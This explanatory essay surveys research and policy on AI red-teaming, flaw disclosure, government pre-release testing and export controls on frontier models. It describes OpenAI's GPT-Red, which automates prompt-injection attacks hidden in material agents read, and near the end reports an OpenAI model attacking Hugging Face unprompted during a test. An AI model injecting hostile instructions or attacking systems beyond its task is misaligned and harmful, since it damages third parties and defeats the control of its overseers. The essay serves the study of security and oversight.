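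The list overlaps with questions that Feffer and colleagues drew up in 2024, which also cover the make-up of the team, the acceptable level of risk and who is responsible for the fix. Ji and Shea-Blymyer add evidence that practitioners want this kind of report. From the 2026 experiment on instructions, Feffer and colleagues concluded that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing the instructions behind it, which is another reason to disclose the method. Where the exact wording could help an attacker, they suggest describing its main features instead.

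The poster's abstract does not describe the 17 practitioners or their employers, so it is hard to judge whether the practitioners' agreement extends to the companies that disclose least.

### Incentives and government testing

Agreement on what to report will not matter much if companies have no reason to report it. CSET considered making developers legally liable for harm, which might encourage more thorough testing. But the harm from an AI system's output is difficult to quantify, and a liable company might still keep its tests secret. CSET thought narrower rules were more politically feasible, such as rules to protect children or prevent nonconsensual sexual images. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies also have commercial reasons to test, since business customers want chatbots that behave consistently and do not make things up.

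The US government has also arranged to test models itself. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to new models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Officials were then alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all the major American frontier developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

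The centre had already carried out more than 40 assessments, and the new agreements allow it to test models with some safeguards reduced or removed, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026). Officials can therefore compare models with and without safeguards, as CSET had recommended a year earlier. Participation is voluntary, so the arrangement depends on the companies' continued cooperation. CSET's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026) notes that Ji commented on the agreements for CNN but does not quote her.

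### GPT-Red and automated testing

In 2024 Ji and Shea-Blymyer had mixed views on automation. Programs such as Inspect and Microsoft's PyRIT spare testers from running the same prompt many times by hand, but people still have to decide which failures to look for and whether an answer is harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system that also devises the attacks, specialising in prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in web pages, emails and other material that an AI agent reads.

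OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, rewarding it whenever it made another model fail and rewarding the defending models for resisting the attack and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from an earlier contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and human red-teamers in 13%.

CSET's 2025 post described red-teaming as a way to measure security that does not improve it. Measurement and improvement are harder to separate with GPT-Red, because OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. For a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, however, OpenAI told MIT Technology Review only that the success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 23%, down from more than 90% against GPT-5. Because these figures come from different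 sets of attacks, either one alone could mislead readers about how secure the model is.

Ji told the magazine that self-play was a good approach and that the results looked very promising. She expected human expertise to remain very important and wanted a way to tell where human testing is most needed. OpenAI's results suggest two such areas. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and at those that use images, and that OpenAI expects human testers to cover both. People also still define the task, since each of GPT-Red's training scenarios came with a threat model that specified what GPT-Red could control and what counted as a successful attack.

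### Reporting flaws after release

Users and outside researchers will find flaws that the developers' own tests missed. Cybersecurity has an established process for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software company about the weakness privately and gives it time to fix the problem before making it public. If other companies' products have the same weakness, a coordinating body can alert them too. Many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and some pay for reports through bug bounty programs.

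AI companies have nothing as well developed. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) presented a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields, and called on the companies to protect independent researchers and set up shared systems for reporting and coordination. Coordination matters because many products can depend on one model. A flaw in that model may recur in dozens of products, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

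Longpre and two colleagues launched a reporting website, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Researchers often did not know what to report or where to send it, and had to fill in a separate form for each recipient. Recipients rarely shared what they learned with others who needed to know. FLARE-AI is meant to send a single report to everyone concerned. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

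Ji called FLARE-AI "a really good initiative" in a WIRED interview for Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026). She agreed with FLARE-AI's creators that existing ways to report flaws are fragmented and that AI models are black boxes, and said she supported anything that makes AI more transparent. The 2025 recommendations in her posts on red-teaming had already pointed to public disclosure in cybersecurity as a model for AI.

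AI flaws are harder to handle than ordinary software vulnerabilities. Security specialists can usually agree that a program lets an intruder in. But FLARE-AI also accepts reports of problems such as a chatbot that encourages delusions, and Avijit Ghosh, one of its creators, told Knight that companies apply different standards to these. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest dealt with similar disagreements by using the model card and requiring statistical evidence, but a member of the public with one alarming conversation may be unable to supply it. AI flaws can also be harder to fix, because a model trained to refuse one harmful request may still answer a similar one.

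Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warned that trivial reports could overwhelm a public reporting system and said that such a system needs the backing of organisations that people trust. In June 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that could help provide that backing. It would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them.

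## Views on who should manage AI and cyber risk

Ji has also written about how to divide responsibility for AI risk between AI companies, the organisations that use their products and the government. Since 2023, she and her co-authors have wanted the government to do more.

### Preparing for frontier models

In July 2023, CSET and Google DeepMind held a virtual roundtable on where AI was heading. The ten participants summarised the discussion in *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji and colleagues, 2023). Toner, Ji and Bansemer came from CSET, and Lucy Lim, Matt Botvinick and Mikel Rodriguez from Google DeepMind. The others, according to *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023) from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), were Court Corley of PNNL, Chris Painter of the model-testing group ARC Evals, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,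 and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley.

The title is ice hockey advice from Wayne Gretzky, and the authors wanted policymakers to prepare for future models. Developers were already extending language models to handle images and sound, use software tools, plan further ahead, remember more and interact with other AI systems. All five abilities are now common in AI agents.

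A model that can plan and use tools can do more damage than one that only writes text. Companies had therefore begun testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people or making copies of themselves. The authors thought these tests could at best give early warning of some risks. A company might then have to report a worrying result and add safeguards.

Several participants thought industry had too much responsibility for managing risk. They wanted the government to have enough technical expertise to design and run tests itself. Outside testing organisations could help, but the government would still need its own capacity for oversight. CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”* adds that policymakers and developers should consider crisis plans for AI accidents. Developers should also decide in advance how to warn the authorities and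 other developers if they discover a dangerous capability.

PNNL reported that the participants also discussed a voluntary scheme, modelled on one in cybersecurity, that would let companies disclose problems without becoming liable for them. Four of the ten authors worked for companies that such policies would affect, so the report is more a record of what insiders could agree on than an independent assessment.

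### Advice for organisations that use AI

In June 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and banking. Microsoft paid for the workshop and the report on it. Ji and three CSET colleagues organised the workshop and wrote the report with 11 others, including people from Microsoft, Ericsson and PNC Financial Services.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports a wide gap between large and small organisations. A national bank can hire AI specialists, but a water company that serves a few thousand people may have neither the money nor usable data from its old equipment. The paper recommends more mutual assistance, like a programme in the electricity industry that sends cybersecurity staff to help other companies in an emergency.

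Even large organisations were unsure who was in charge of AI risk, which one participant called a "hot potato" that executives tossed to each other. Infrastructure companies are also used to rules that they either meet or break, but an AI system produces a given result only with some probability. Crichton and colleagues recommended putting a named person or group in charge of AI risk, which in a small company could be an existing manager. They also advised caution about using newer AI for critical tasks. In the government and industry sources they reviewed, they found no explicit case of generative AI running physical equipment.

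Participants also complained about having too much guidance. NIST has separate frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and privacy. The cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each have a section on protective measures, but the AI framework does not, so a company has to work out for itself which measures apply to an AI system.

*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (2025) was CSET's response to this problem. It combined overlapping recommendations, reducing more than 7,000 to 258 across 34 topics. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*, an organisation would otherwise need at least seven frameworks to cover roughly the same ground. Each recommendation has an "AI score", which helps show where new AI guidance overlaps with what organisations already do.

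The sequel, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), connects the recommendations to practical steps. It draws on more than 1,200 resources and organises the steps by what to do, when, how, why, who should do it and at which level of the organisation.

Suppose a small water company wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills. It could look up the topic on handling personal information in the 2025 framework, then use the 2026 guide to work out a specific step, such as removing customers' names and addresses from the data it sends to the chatbot's supplier (what). It would do this before launch (when), at the data level (where), and give the job to whichever team manages customer records (who). It could find suitable techniques in the guide's references (how) and follow a link back to the framework for the recommendation behind the step (why).

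This method shows what experts often recommend, which is not always what works best. And 258 recommendations are still a lot for a water company with a handful of office staff. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that their advice is too general for many organisations and plan to adapt it to particular uses. They stopped collecting resources in late 2025, a few months before Anthropic's Mythos changed the debate about AI and hacking.

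### Testing a proposal by its assumptions

Policymakers also receive more advice than they can easily compare. In *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025), Narayanan, Ji, Venkatram and Ngor Luong suggested examining what would have to be true for each proposal to work. They applied this method to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, a plan from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, a framework from four US senators, and SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

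For each proposal, the authors first identified why its supporters wanted to govern AI, what they wanted to govern, who would do it and how. They then looked for the assumptions connecting these answers. SB-1047, for example, would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors to check that they were obeying the law. The "who" is the auditor and the "how" is an audit, so the bill assumes that there are enough competent auditors with sufficient access to the models.

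Four of the five proposals depend on that assumption, which is doubtful. Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that some auditors lack independence and that audit standards are often poorly defined. A legislator undecided between the proposals could therefore start by supporting better auditing, which would help most of them. All five also require companies, users and officials to share information, so better channels for sharing it would be useful whichever became law.

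The authors did not recommend any of the five. Their method is good for finding prerequisites, but it can't be used to settle the choice between proposals whose supporters have different goals. It also doesn't address when to act, because the proposals rarely covered timing, which was one of the main issues in the 2026 dispute over access to Mythos.

### State AI laws

Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan took a clearer position on state laws in The Hill, where they opposed a proposed ten-year ban on them. The Senate rejected the ban in July 2025. In The National Interest, they later analysed an executive order that was another attempt to limit state laws.

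The main argument for limiting state laws is that companies would otherwise have to follow many different sets of rules. Ji had heard this complaint from participants in the 2024 workshop, who described a patchwork of state rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Some feared the same would happen with AI. Crichton and colleagues recommended harmonising the rules.

Someone can want consistent rules and still oppose the ban, because a national law could replace conflicting state laws with a common standard, but a ban without such a law would mostly remove rules. The case for state laws is therefore stronger when Congress is unlikely to act. In 2026, Ji told the Nexus Podcast that she found the deadlock over AI policy very frustrating and was not optimistic that Congress would end it. By then, California had passed SB-53, a narrower successor to SB-1047.

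### The case against relying on blocked models

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to secure their software. The federal government later imposed and then revoked export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Ji told the podcast that she believed one reason for the controls was a report about a South Korean company in Glasswing. As she understood it, officials suspected the company of links to China and feared that Chinese companies would get access to Mythos. She also said that Anthropic had set up Glasswing without the government's permission, and that officials were frustrated at having to rely on Anthropic to tell them who was taking part. She called the controls a "knee-jerk response".

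In a July 2026 article for the news site CyberScoop, *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create*, she and Lohn argued that such controls can only be temporary because other developers catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close behind Mythos. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that early research suggested might be as good at cybersecurity as the latest American models. Once a company has published a model's weights, an export control on a competitor's model does not stop people from using the published one.

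Ji and Lohn concluded that the only long-term solution is to invest in defence. AI companies can help through programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which aims to secure infrastructure and open-source software. Their models are good at finding vulnerabilities and writing patches, but somebody also has to check that each patch works and install it without breaking anything else. This is especially hard in critical infrastructure, where systems are fragile and must run continuously, and there are too few staff.

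They also thought that AI companies have the wrong incentives to lead national defence. A company benefits from good publicity and from securing software it uses, but it answers to its owners, not the public. Ji added on the podcast that, although she believed the people running these programmes had good intentions, their employers were racing to release better models, and some might be preparing to sell shares to the public. Product deadlines can also leave safety teams less time for testing than they want.

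She saw mixed motives in Anthropic's early warnings to officials about Mythos. The warnings gave the government time to plan, but they also helped the company repair a difficult relationship with the government and present itself as a leader.

Ji and Lohn wanted the government to keep its traditional role of collecting threat information from companies and agencies and issuing guidance, and to remain in charge of responding to attacks. They named three priorities: measuring the country's exposure, testing how systems perform under attack, and recovering faster. The article's argument about who is responsible is stronger than its plan for what to do, which does not include a cost estimate or name a lead agency.

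### Could a restriction buy useful time?

Even a temporary restriction may be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. Ji said on the podcast that people often describe the best models as six to nine months ahead of open ones, which would give defenders that long to fix weaknesses. She left open whether this window exists, how long it is and whether anyone can lengthen it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. But if GLM-5.2 really matched the leading American models, their lead over open models lasted only about three months. A general trend does not reliably predict when a particular competitor will catch up.

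The value of a few months' delay also depends on how fast defenders can patch their systems. A power plant, for example, might be able to shut down its control system for maintenance only once every six months. A six-month restriction would give its engineers one chance to install a patch, but a three-month restriction might give them none. Ji thought patching could take months or even years, and wanted people with direct experience to publish estimates. Without those estimates, nobody can tell how much protection a delay provides.

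Preparation also takes up some of the window. From what Ji had heard, staff running the AI companies' defence programmes first had to work out whom to contact in each industry, then give seminars on what AI can do. Attackers can start using a new model much sooner because they do not have to worry about breaking the systems they attack. She thought the balance currently favoured attackers somewhat.

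A temporary restriction is therefore easiest to justify when it keeps attackers out and lets defenders in, as Anthropic intended with Glasswing. Export controls are less suitable because they can also exclude defenders in allied countries. The CyberScoop article criticises blocking models but does not directly assess this kind of staged access. Ji and Lohn welcomed the companies' commitment to improving defence.

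Others want restrictions that last longer. Two of the proposals that Narayanan and colleagues studied, the scholars' paper and the senators' framework, would require licences for some frontier models. The senators would base theirs on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Locked Down*, Leicht notes that governments have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, including missiles and supercomputers. That history weakens any claim that control always fails. But anyone can copy an open-weight model almost for free, unlike a missile, which is a physical object that is expensive to make.

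Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, agree with much of Ji and Lohn's reasoning. They argue that controlling which models people develop and use becomes harder as the number of developers grows and blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They therefore want society to reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it is widely available, as a complement to restrictions rather than a replacement. Their co-author Markus Anderljung was also first author of the scholars' paper in favour of licensing.

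Ji would probably reply that restrictions have drawbacks even when they work for a while. On the podcast, she compared blocking one model after another to whack-a-mole, with no clear threshold for which models are too dangerous. She said that overusing export controls weakens them, and that officials could better spend the time and money on defence. This objection is strong against improvised controls like those of 2026, but weaker against a short restriction with a clear threshold and a plan for what defenders will do in the meantime. That kind of restriction would be part of the long-term strategy that she and Lohn want.

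### Lost federal capacity

*AI Governance at the Frontier* noted that giving the government most of the oversight makes sense only if the government has the resources for it. Ji and Lohn's argument makes the same assumption, but they wrote that the federal government had cut resources to key agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and that AI companies had filled the gap.

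Ji said on the podcast that the government was less able to deal with the new threats than a year or two before, and that even returning to the earlier level would be an improvement. Many people had left the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared to be its main voice on AI and cybersecurity. She was glad that he took the risks seriously, but she found the arrangement unusual and wondered whether his other duties would interfere.

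Ji also wanted routine work done. Congress had still not renewed a 2015 cybersecurity law, and the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities had nearly lost its funding in 2025. She thought Congress was more likely to help through annual spending bills, for example by funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, than through a major AI law. She called Gold Eagle, a new federal cybersecurity initiative, a step in the right direction, but said it would have been more useful in January and that its success would depend on details the government had not yet released.

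Ji and Lohn want the government to take the leading role, although they think it is currently poorly prepared to do so. Their argument can still hold because they also want to rebuild the government's capacity, but companies will probably keep doing some of its work in the meantime. This also makes a temporary restriction more valuable, because both the government and defenders need time.

### AI agents as attackers

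Better-funded agencies would still need to know what kind of attacker to prepare for. In 2026, an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. Ji said on the podcast that this was closer to misalignment than misuse, and the incident added to her doubts about whether threat models based on people apply to AI agents.

Analysts can track a group of human hackers because its members tend to reuse the same methods. But an AI agent given a harmless task may attack a target that no criminal or spy would have chosen, because doing so helps it finish the task. Ji thought there was not yet enough data on such incidents to build good threat models. She also said the public and the government have little insight into how AI companies secure the powerful models they test and use internally before release. Neither export controls on released models nor the extra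 time a delayed release gives defenders would address the risk from these unreleased models.
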